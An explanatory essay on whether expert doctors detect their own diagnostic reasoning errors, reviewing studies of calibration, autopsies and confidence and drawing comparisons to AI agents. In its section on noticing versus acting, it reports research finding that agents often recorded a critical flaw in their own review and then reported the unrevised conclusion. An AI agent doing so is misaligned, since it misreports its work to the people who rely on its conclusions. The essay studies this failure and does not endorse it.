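# Do experts notice when their reasoning is going wrong? Evidence from diagnostic error, and what it means for AI agents

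## The claim, and what would count as noticing

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or badly delayed. Research on these errors draws on medicine and cognitive psychology, and much of it concerns metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. A doctor making a diagnosis usually cannot look up the right answer, so the practical question is whether the doctor's confidence drops when the reasoning behind it has gone wrong.

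To diagnose a patient, a doctor gathers information, forms hypotheses about the cause, tests them, and revises them as results come in, often several times. For example, when a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, the doctor asks about the pain, suspects the heart, orders a heart tracing and a blood test, and then keeps or changes the suspicion. Later steps depend on earlier ones. Doctors order tests for conditions they have thought of, so a disease that nobody considered at the start may never be tested for. The medical literature names two ways this process goes wrong. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or the first hypothesis. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately and no longer considering alternatives. Unlike a doctor who closes prematurely, one who anchors may still be weighing evidence, though badly.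 Premature closure is among the faults that reviewers of real misdiagnoses report most often.

AI agents, meaning systems that use a language model to pursue a task, also work through a chain of reasoning steps and actions, such as searching for documents or running code. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies agents whose steps each consist of a written thought, an action, and the observation that comes back. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of these steps on one task. The counterpart of premature closure is premature commitment, in which the agent settles on one interpretation so early that it shuts out useful revision. Mehta and Datta point out that settling early is not a fault in itself, since the interpretation may be right.

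Many people assume that human experts have a protection against unnoticed reasoning errors that AI agents lack. The strongest form of this claim is that experts feel growing doubt as their chain of reasoning becomes less reliable, without prompting and before anyone knows the outcome. The doubt must also be strong enough to make them slow down, check or ask for help. Experts can sometimes be wrong, or be unable to explain what bothers them, and the claim can still hold. But their doubt has to depend on how reliable their reasoning is, so someone who feels uneasy in every hard case, whether right or wrong, does not fit the claim.

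### Who holds it

Much of the claim's appeal goes back to the psychologist Gary Klein, who in the 1980s studied how fire commanders decide under time pressure. The commanders usually came up with only one option, rather than the two that Klein and colleagues had expected them to compare. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how a commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, thinks first of the action that fits, and imagines carrying it out. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves to the next most plausible action. The method therefore includes a check before the commander acts. Researchers in the same tradition found nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first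 explain how.

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, a philosopher who wrote about professional work, described something similar, which he called reflection-in-action. Skilled practitioners act fluently until something surprises them, then rethink what they are doing while still doing it. Because surprise triggers this rethinking, reasoning that goes wrong while every new fact seems to fit would not prompt it.

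Recent papers on AI explicitly contrast human metacognition with that of machines. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) write that metacognition gives humans "the ability to recover from compounding errors", even where a machine is better at the individual subtasks. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 800 trajectories of agents attempting scientific research. They describe the human researcher as working in a closed loop of checking, judging and re-planning that the agents lack. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the strongest claim, that humans monitor their uncertainty and can withhold judgment, while language models "lack metacognition entirely". The claim about language models is too strong, since in work cited in *Agentic Cognitive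 Depth* (2026), models' self-reported confidence correlates with whether they are correct. The evidence about humans is also thin. Fei and colleagues did not test human researchers on their tasks, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote a perspective piece.

Mineault and colleagues divide the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time, measuring length by how long a human needs. If the risk of failure per minute of task were constant, this ratio would be about 0.32. It is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for humans. A low ratio means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that the risk of failure shrinks as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues offer metacognition as one explanation for the human figure, alongside learning within the task and sudden insight.

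The ratio doesn't show that the risk of failure falls during a task. If half of all tasks had a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%, the average risk would start at 5.5% a minute. After half an hour it would be about 1.5%, because nearly all the surviving attempts would be at the easier tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for the type of curve researchers usually fit to such data, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising whenever the ratio is below a quarter. The models' 0.2 and the humans' 0.04 are both below that threshold. Toby Ord's change of view is another reason for some caution. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed a constant risk and took it as a hint that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. By 2026, according to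 Zhao, Ord had concluded that the risk falls during a task. Zhao argues that the curves cannot establish that either.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent a career showing where intuition fails. They expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 article, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, and a commander soon sees whether it did. The price of a single stock offers no such signs, so experience with stocks makes people more confident but not more skilled.

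Diagnosis mostly meets the condition about regularity, and Kahneman and Klein count medicine among the fields of fairly high validity, but feedback is a problem. *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy* (Zwaan and Hautz, 2019) points out that emergency doctors often never hear that a colleague changed the diagnosis after the patient went up to a ward or home. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) adds that a doctor may not find out about an error because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another treatment centre, or dies. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a feel for which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so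 gave them the disease.

A feeling of doubt is an intuition, so the same conditions should apply to it. To learn which doubts to trust, a doctor would have to find out what happened both in the cases that felt wrong and in the cases that felt fine, but nobody has a reason to follow up the cases that felt fine.

However, experts do seem to learn where their knowledge ends when their profession has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who work under these conditions, typically refuse to give judgments outside their competence. Physicians are a mixed case. They appear on both a published list of professions with real expertise and the matching list of professions without it, because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

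### Why doubt should build up along a chain

Suppose a diagnosis takes ten steps, each step is 95% reliable, the steps fail independently, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty steps it is 36%. The doctor can be justifiably 95% sure of each step, yet by the tenth should be only 60% sure of the whole diagnosis. A doctor who judged each step on its own would never feel anything unusual. To judge how likely the whole diagnosis is to be right, the doctor has to combine the doubt from every step so far.

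Uncertainty is easy to lose when a judgment is passed along. *LProp* (2026) describes how this happens in agents. When one step hands on its result without the uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a firm premise. The medical counterpart would be a "probable pneumonia" in the evening notes that has become "pneumonia" by morning.

Steps in real reasoning are seldom independent, and this changes the sum. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their outcomes have correlation *ρ*, then

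P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In their example, the success of two steps depends on a coin flip. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, they are both right together half the time, although multiplying their individual success rates gives a quarter. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each is still right half the time, but they are never both right. With two steps at 95%, the formula gives 90.25% for independent errors and 95% for errors that always occur together. Ten such steps that always succeeded or failed together would all be correct 95% of the time, compared with 60% if their errors were independent.

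When errors tend to occur together, multiplying the success rates of individual steps makes a chain look less reliable than it is. Lin and colleagues observed this in two models playing ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. But when errors cluster, agreement between steps also loses its value as a check. A doctor who decides early that the problem is the heart may read the next three findings as signs of heart disease. If the findings agree only because of that first guess, they tell the doctor little more than the guess did. Most of the doubt in such a chain belongs at the beginning, and it should not shrink because the later steps fit together.

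These calculations hold only if nobody corrects a mistake, but doctors can go back and revise. If a doctor noticed and fixed half of the errors as they occurred, each of the ten independent steps would effectively be 97.5% reliable, and the whole chain would be sound 78% of the time instead of 60%.

### Three links

Psychologists usually split metacognition into two processes, following a framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990. Fraundorf and colleagues explain it with a doctor who judges whether they know enough to treat a patient (monitoring) and then treats, looks something up or refers the patient elsewhere (control). For the claim about experts it helps to divide monitoring again, because a warning sign can exist without anyone registering it. That leaves three things to test:

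1. Some signal varies with the chance of being wrong.
2. The person notices the signal.
3. The person acts on it.

The signal that reasoning is going wrong could be a feeling of effort, a hesitation, or a finding that does not fit. Zwaan and Hautz single out fluency, which is how easy a judgment feels compared with how hard one expected it to be. It is far from obvious that fluency drops when reasoning goes wrong. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people overconfident. A wrong diagnosis that seems to explain everything might therefore feel more convincing with each step.

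People can fail to notice an influence on their judgment even when it is large and measurable. In a standard anchoring experiment, researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then ask both groups to estimate the average cost. Kahneman and Klein put the expected difference between the two groups' estimates at around $35,000. People influenced by an anchor confidently deny that it affected them, though researchers can see the effect by comparing the groups.

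People can also notice a problem and do nothing. Fraundorf and colleagues cite experiments in which participants sometimes did not seek help even when their confidence was low, and suggest that the time it takes and the fear of looking bad to colleagues may be part of the reason. Agents show the same gap, which *Agentic Cognitive Depth* calls monitoring without control. In 82.5% of the analyses Fei and colleagues examined, the agent recorded a critical flaw during its own review and then reported the unrevised conclusion. This was the most common of the 45 patterns they tracked, though an AI judge assigned the labels and they treat this family of faults as less certain than the others.

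The losses at each step compound here as well. If a signal accompanied 80% of errors, and a doctor noticed 80% of those signals and acted properly on 80% of the ones they noticed, the doctor would catch about 51% of the errors.

All three links hold in some simple tasks. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a procedure by the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, in which people answer general-knowledge questions, lose money for wrong answers, and may decline to answer. Afterwards they must go back and answer every question. People are much more likely to answer incorrectly on the questions they had declined, so they had some sense of what they did not know and acted on it. The claim about experts, though, concerns doubt that arises unprompted during a long chain of reasoning. In this task each question stood alone, and the experimenter offered the option of declining.

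The design has two features that any good test of doctors needs. It records doubt before anyone reveals the answer, since doctors who already know they made a mistake may remember unease they didn't feel. It also includes correct answers. If doctors recall doubt in 40% of their errors, that figure means little unless we also know how often they felt the same doubt in cases they diagnosed correctly.

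### Doubt about the patient and doubt about the reasoning

Chest pain by itself points to a heart attack only about one time in five, according to Zwaan and Hautz. A doctor who knows nothing more about the patient should be unsure of the diagnosis, and that doubt is a sign of good reasoning. A doctor can separately doubt their own reasoning, wondering whether they skipped a question, relied too much on the referral letter, or stopped looking too soon. A further test may settle doubt about the diagnosis, but doubt about the reasoning calls for going back over the steps, because another test ordered under the same mistaken idea may not help.

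Uncertainty about a diagnosis and faulty reasoning can occur separately. Zwaan and Hautz describe skilled clinicians who are comfortable with their plan while still unsure of the diagnosis, because they are confident they have excluded everything that needs immediate action. In premature closure, the doctor's reasoning is at fault even though they are sure about the patient.

Kahneman and Klein write that experts who spot an anomaly are detecting a break in the pattern of the situation outside them. They see no comparable skill, even among experts, at telling one's own correct intuitions from faulty ones. If they are right, Klein's commanders and the neonatal nurses are evidence about how experts read buildings and infants, and the claim that experts also notice their own mistakes needs separate evidence.

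Zwaan and Hautz note that when a patient does not respond to treatment as expected, the doctor has a cue to reconsider the diagnosis and ask for help. This works if the error has a visible effect and the doctor does not explain it away. Such cues also complicate measurement, because a doctor asked "How sure are you of this diagnosis?" may have either kind of doubt in mind, or both.

### Two doctors, each right in 70 of 100 cases

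Researchers can judge a doctor's stated confidence by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination, which Fraundorf and colleagues call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high or low that confidence is on average. A doctor can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, or the reverse.

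Doctor A states 70% confidence in every case. Doctor B states 95% confidence whenever the diagnosis is right and 85% when it is wrong.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 22 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Doctor A is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of any error. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any forecaster who always states the average success rate. Doctor B is badly overconfident, yet a colleague who reviewed only the cases below 90% would find all 30 errors without reviewing any of the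 other 70 cases. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination. It is nearly the same for both doctors, though slightly better for Doctor A.

Researchers disagree about which standard matters more for physicians. Zwaan and Hautz hold that calibration is key. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, argue that doctors seldom need to rate their overall performance but often need to pick out the particular case in which to slow down, which is closer to discrimination. The claim that experts' doubt rises when their reasoning fails is mainly about discrimination.

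But calibration affects what the doctor does next. A colleague who has seen Doctor B's record can use the 90% cut-off. Doctor B hasn't seen it and feels 85% sure in the cases that are wrong, which doesn't feel like a reason to stop. Doctors' stated confidence is often higher than their accuracy, so a doctor's doubt may be useful to someone else but too weak to make the doctor check.

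## Reviews of diagnoses that turned out wrong

One way to study failed reasoning is to collect wrong diagnoses and trace their causes. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) did this with 100 errors involving internists, doctors who treat adults mostly without surgery. The researchers found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. They read each case's records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Ninety of the cases involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

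The researchers sorted the causes of the diagnostic errors into three groups. No-fault causes include a disease that appears in an unusual way. System-related causes are problems with policies, procedures, teamwork or communication. A blog post on the study, *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005), gives the example of a patient who missed a clinic appointment and so never heard that a biopsy had found cancer. Cognitive causes are faults in what the doctor knew, or in how the doctor gathered information or put it together.

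Seven cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues counted 548 factors, an average of almost six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74. Both contributed to 46 cases, only cognitive factors to 28, and only system-related factors to 19. In the 26 cases without a cognitive factor, a doctor who looked for a flaw in their own reasoning would probably have found none.

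Most of the cognitive problems arose when doctors put the information together. Premature closure was the most common cause. Missing knowledge was uncommon, although researchers still dispute how much diagnostic error comes from biased thinking and how much from gaps in knowledge.

Premature closure describes only what a doctor did. The doctor may have felt no doubt, or may have felt some and carried on. Interviews can't show which, because by then the doctors know they were wrong.

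### Errors on ordinary wards

Cases that reach a review through autopsies and incident reports are likely to be severe, so Graber and colleagues' percentages may not hold for everyday errors. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) by taking patients from five Swiss hospitals in random order. Two internists read each record from admission onwards and scored it with a standard questionnaire. The team stopped once it had at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error, by which point it had reviewed 347 patients and found errors in 52 (15%). Forty-three of the 52 came to some harm, but only five to major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a threat to life.

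Other reviews give different rates, mainly because they count different things in different patients. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* that harmful errors affect 7.2% of general medical patients at one American hospital. The comparable Swiss figure is 12.4%, but Marx and colleagues suggest that their definition was broader because it included missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis. Among patients who died or moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals, reviewers found errors in 23%. Jeffrey Schnipper, who worked on that review, cautioned in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that it does not show how common errors are in hospital overall.

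The Swiss reviewers most often found that doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, an error that resembles premature closure. This happened in 40 of the 52 patients. In 31, doctors had ordered a needed test late or not at all, and in 26 they had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

In one of the Swiss cases, doctors recognised their uncertainty about a possible blood clot but missed an error in their diagnosis of a skin infection. The patient arrived with a fever, a racing pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test also raised the possibility of a clot. They found none in the leg, but an allergy ruled out the usual scan of the lungs, so they gave blood thinners as a precaution and planned a different scan. Overnight the patient's blood pressure fell and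 the patient needed oxygen, which the doctors attributed to a clot in the lungs. The real cause was necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue beneath the skin. The doctors had mistaken it for erysipelas, and surgeons operated the next morning.

In another case, a patient with pancreatic cancer had a fever and a tender abdomen. The doctors considered an infection of the abdominal fluid but thought the cancer was a more likely explanation. The next day a marker of inflammation rose sharply, so they sampled the fluid and found the infection. Marx and colleagues counted this as an error because of the delay, but the doctors did revise their judgment when new evidence came in. Dalal and colleagues estimated that 62% of harmful errors were delays, in which someone did eventually reach the right diagnosis. Error rates don't show whether doubt, a routine test result or the patient's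 decline led to these corrections.

### Certainty before death and findings at autopsy

Few reviews compare how certain a diagnosis was with whether it was right. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, made this comparison for patients who died in one intensive care unit in 1998 and 1999. The records of 126 patients who had an autopsy fell into three levels of certainty before death. Three intensive care specialists then judged whether the autopsy had confirmed the diagnosis or revealed a new one, and whether knowing about the new one would probably have changed the treatment. A meeting abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the full breakdown:

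| Certainty before death | Diagnosis fully confirmed | New diagnosis, treatment probably the same | New diagnosis, treatment probably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues concluded that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. The figures for the most serious errors, in the last column of the table, fit that conclusion. They give an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But there were only 12 such errors, five of them in patients whose diagnosis had seemed completely certain. With so few cases, a real relationship between certainty and error could go undetected.

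Podbregar and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for the confirmed diagnoses. They report no significant difference between the groups, but the share of diagnoses that were confirmed falls from 60% to 34% as uncertainty grows. A chi-squared test comparing confirmed with unconfirmed diagnoses gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 3% of the time. Certainty did seem to carry some information about whether a diagnosis would be confirmed, though not much (the AUROC is about 0.63).

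The table also suggests overconfidence, since autopsies found something new in 40% of the patients whose diagnosis had seemed completely certain. Fewer than 40% of those diagnoses may have been wrong, because a patient can have both the disease the doctors named and another one.

The design has other weaknesses. The researchers worked from records after the patients had died, and the meeting abstract calls complete certainty "golden standard" certainty, which sounds more like a description of how strong the evidence was than of how sure a doctor felt. Fewer than half of the patients who died had an autopsy, and doctors were more likely to get one when the diagnosis was in doubt. The most serious weakness is that the study included only patients who died, so it leaves out any who survived after a doctor's doubt led to a better diagnosis.

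In a much larger study of 1,152 autopsies, Cameron and McGoogan (1981) found a closer match between confidence and accuracy. The clinicians' confidence in the main diagnosis "bore a fairly close relationship" to how often the autopsy confirmed it. Even so, about a quarter of the diagnoses they had called "fairly certain" were wrong. Cameron and McGoogan asked about the main diagnosis, while Podbregar and colleagues counted any new active disease, which may explain part of the difference.

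The intensive care unit does not seem to have been unusually prone to error. Its rate of treatable fatal errors was 9.5%. *Changes in rates of autopsy-detected diagnostic errors over time* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2003) found a similar rate across 53 sets of autopsies, in which a median of 9.0% of autopsies revealed an error likely to have affected the outcome.

### Doubt in the notes

Doctors also express doubt in their notes. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* studied trauma patients and counted a diagnosis as uncertain if the notes included a word such as "possibly" or "maybe", or a question mark. "Probably" counted as certain. Doctors expressed uncertainty about 571 of 1,517 serious injuries. When they marked an injury as uncertain, it was less likely to be real. Writing down possible injuries also meant that doctors missed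 fewer, because it kept those injuries under consideration.

Cifra, Custer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Among Critically Ill Children Admitted to the PICU*, looked for similar signs of uncertainty in the admission notes of 882 children in four paediatric intensive care units and found them in 228 cases. An earlier analysis of the same children had identified 13 diagnostic errors. The admission notes showed uncertainty in 10 of those cases, compared with a quarter of the rest. The risk of an error was therefore about 4.4% when the notes showed uncertainty and 0.5% when they did not.

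This is better evidence for a warning signal than anything in the autopsy studies, although with only 13 errors the true difference could be much smaller or larger. In most of these errors, doubt was on record from the first day, which also goes against the idea that doctors err because they have no doubts.

Most of that doubt was probably about the patient, though. Uncertainty was more common in children who were sicker, had unusual symptoms or arrived outside normal hours. These cases are harder for anyone, so errors and doubt would rise together even if no doctor could sense a flaw in their own reasoning. The odds of uncertainty were also about 3.6 times as high when the senior doctor and the junior doctor or advanced practitioner had recorded different diagnoses. A doctor working alone would not have that disagreement as a cue.

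When the notes show no doubt, it is hard to tell whether the doctor had any. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, a study of an acute hospital in the United Kingdom, about half of the working diagnoses named a single condition, and nearly three quarters of those showed no uncertainty. Some of these cases may have been straightforward. But the study found that doctors below consultant level recorded uncertainty in an "ad hoc, implicit and discretionary" way, so a diagnosis written only as "pneumonia" might come from a doctor who was sure or from one who was worried and in a hurry.

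### Reviewers who know the ending

People who review an error know how the case ended, and this affects how they judge the reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

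The reviewers also could not agree on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If reviewers are generally this unreliable, the finding that premature closure is the most common cause of error deserves less weight than its frequent repetition suggests. Hindsight seems especially likely to affect judgments of premature closure, because a doctor who settles on a diagnosis quickly looks efficient if it turns out to be right.

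Reviewers can reduce the effect of hindsight. Marx and colleagues had reviewers read each record in chronological order and make more concrete judgments than naming a bias, such as whether a doctor had ordered a needed test late. But they classified these faults only in the 52 patients with a confirmed error, so they did not measure how often doctors had also neglected alternatives in the other 295 patients. The review of the 29 American hospitals did use patients without errors as a comparison, and it linked errors most strongly to faults in assessing patients and in choosing and interpreting tests. However, the same reviewers judged both the faults and the errors, so hindsight could have strengthened that link too.

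Even deciding whether an error had happened was difficult. The two Swiss reviewers agreed on 86% of patients, but mainly because most cases plainly involved no error. They independently found an error in the same 18 patients and disagreed about 48 others. After discussion with senior colleagues, the team classified 32 of those 48 as errors. The reviewers were experienced internists trained in the method, and they had the whole record and knew what happened next. A doctor in the middle of a case has much less information for judging whether the reasoning so far is sound.

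### Mistakes that doctors caught in time

A review of wrong diagnoses can't measure how often doctors catch their own mistakes, because it leaves out the ones they corrected in time. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients and end up with 150 diagnostic errors, which is the Swiss rate. At the first, doctors' reasoning goes wrong 150 times and they never notice. At the second, it goes wrong 300 times, and in half of those cases a doctor becomes uneasy, checks and corrects the mistake. A review of the errors would find 150 failures at each hospital and miss the 150 mistakes that doctors corrected at the second.

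Recording doubt for every patient, as the study of the 882 children did, only partly solves this problem. It lets researchers compare how often doubt came before errors and before correct diagnoses. But some of those diagnoses may have been correct because doubt made a doctor look again, and the comparison counts them as false alarms. If doubt prevents errors, the comparison understates how well doubt predicts them.

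The evidence is fairly good for the first of the three links, a signal that varies with the chance of being wrong. Diagnoses recorded with more certainty were more often right among the injured patients, the children and most of the autopsies, though hard cases could explain much of that. Reviews show that doctors often consider the right diagnosis late or never, but they can't show how often a doctor notices such a mistake in time, or how often acting on doubt works. In the ten children whose doctors recorded their uncertainty, doubt was present from the start but didn't prevent an error, and nobody knows how many other children avoided one because a doctor had the same doubt.

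## Experiments that ask doctors how sure they are

Researchers who review past errors have to infer a doctor's doubt from records and memory, but in an experiment they can ask the doctor directly. They write up a patient whose diagnosis they already know, give the same case to many doctors, and have each doctor name a diagnosis and rate their confidence before hearing the answer.

Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013), in *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, gave 118 American internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors read each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test result. At each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test result, they also said what further help they would want, such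 as more tests, a second opinion or reference material.

CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from a malpractice insurer, describes one case of each kind. In the easier one, a 60-year-old man has had cramping pain in his lower abdomen for three weeks, with anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. In the harder one, a 68-year-old man has a fever, fatigue, aching joints and painful shoulders, but no swollen joints.

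The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence on a ten-point scale was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. If we read those ratings as percentages, confidence fell by 8 points while accuracy fell by about 50, and the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

The 58 points should not be taken literally, because a doctor who answers 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 may mean "fairly confident" rather than "right six times out of ten". The comparison between easier and harder cases is more reliable, because the same doctors used the same scale for both. They gave nearly the same rating to cases that about half of them solved and to cases that almost none of them solved.

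Doctors who were more confident also asked for fewer additional tests. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that physicians did not seek help when they most needed it. That is slightly too strong, because the doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, but looking something up is a mild response when a diagnosis has a 94% chance of being wrong.

The experiment shows that doctors' confidence barely changed with the difficulty of a case. It provides much less evidence about how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same case, because doctors rarely got the two harder cases right. If every doctor answered both, only about 14 of 236 diagnoses were right, which is too few to show whether the doctors who got the answer were surer than those who didn't.

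The way researchers choose hard cases can also make doctors look overconfident. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, caused by a common disease in 70 of them and a rare one in 30. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher who wants a hard case picks one of the 30, the doctor will be wrong with 70% confidence, even though the reasoning was sound. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* that some of the overconfidence in earlier studies may come from unrepresentative cases like this.

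This makes the internists look more reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that experts notice when they are going wrong. A doctor most needs to have doubts when the patient has the rare disease, yet the doctor is no less sure about those patients than about anyone else.

### Doctors who doubted right answers

In another experiment, doctors erred more often in the opposite direction. Charles Friedman of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases, often leaving out the biopsy or scan that would have pointed straight to the diagnosis. They divided the cases into four sets of nine and gave one set to each of 216 people: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), the researchers measured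 confidence indirectly, by having participants rate from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for further help with the case.

Faculty diagnosed 50% of their cases correctly and residents 44%. The average for all three groups was 40%, which implies about 26% for the students. The researchers counted a judgment as aligned if the person was confident and right, or doubtful and wrong. Faculty's judgments were aligned 64% of the time, residents' 63% and students' 78%. Because the students were wrong in about 74% of cases, a student who doubted every answer would have been aligned about 74% of the time. Their higher figure therefore doesn't show that they were better at judging their own accuracy.

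When confidence and correctness did not match, the more common problem was doubt about a right answer. It made up 59% of the residents' mismatches and 64% of the faculty's. These percentages are enough to work out what happened in 100 typical faculty diagnoses:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor confident | 27 | 13 |
| Doctor doubtful | 23 | 37 |

The faculty doubted 74% of their wrong diagnoses, but also 46% of their right ones. That gives an AUROC of about 0.64, and the same calculation for the residents gives about 0.62. The faculty's doubt was informative, since the diagnoses they doubted were wrong 62% of the time and the ones they felt confident about were wrong 33% of the time. But a doctor who asked for help whenever in doubt would have done so in 60 of the 100 cases, including 23 in which the diagnosis was right, and would still have missed 13 errors.

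Friedman thought that unnecessary help could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, but he worried more about the confident errors. His practical interest was in software that advises doctors, and he concluded that it should sometimes advise them without being asked.

Friedman's doctors may have been about as good as Meyer's at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The doctors in Meyer and colleagues' study were rarely right on the harder cases, so they had few right answers to doubt. Suppose Friedman's faculty had faced cases that hard and had still doubted 46% of their right answers and 74% of their wrong ones. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 58 would have been right and 942 wrong. The faculty would have doubted about 27 right answers and felt confident about 245 wrong ones. Overconfidence would have become about nine times as common as underconfidence, even though they were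 no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The two teams also asked different questions, one about confidence and the other about help. A doctor can be fairly sure of a diagnosis and still want to check it, especially if the biopsy is missing, so the question about help is likely to reveal more doubt.

Results from other experiments are just as mixed. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, of which 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. Some found overconfidence and some underconfidence, and there was little evidence of a good match. Only 11 studies compared doctors' confidence in their right and wrong answers, the comparison that matters most for the claim about experts. Aiyer and colleagues did not combine the results into one estimate or grade the studies' quality, so their review does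 not show how large the mismatch typically is.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Lakhlifi and colleagues designed their experiment to measure discrimination. They asked 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists to read 60 short descriptions of patients with a headache and decide whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the descriptions contained at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck or a sudden onset, which made the case urgent under official guidelines. After each decision, the doctors marked their confidence on a line from 50% (a random guess) to 100% (certainty).

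The doctors were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about nine points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. They were typically only four points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The usefulness of a four-point difference depends on how much a doctor's ratings vary for other reasons. To account for this, Lakhlifi and colleagues measured how well the doctors' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and compared that with the best it could have done given the information behind their decisions. A score of 1 would mean that the doctors' confidence used all of that information. The doctors averaged about 0.6, which is typical of people judging what they have seen or heard.

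The doctors did not notice which cases were hard. Median accuracy was 58% when a description contained a single warning sign and about 87% when it contained none or at least two, but confidence was much the same in all of them. A doctor who has overlooked a warning sign has one less reason to feel uneasy, and the doctors were slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case (84%) than when they raised a false alarm (82%), although a missed emergency is usually the worse mistake.

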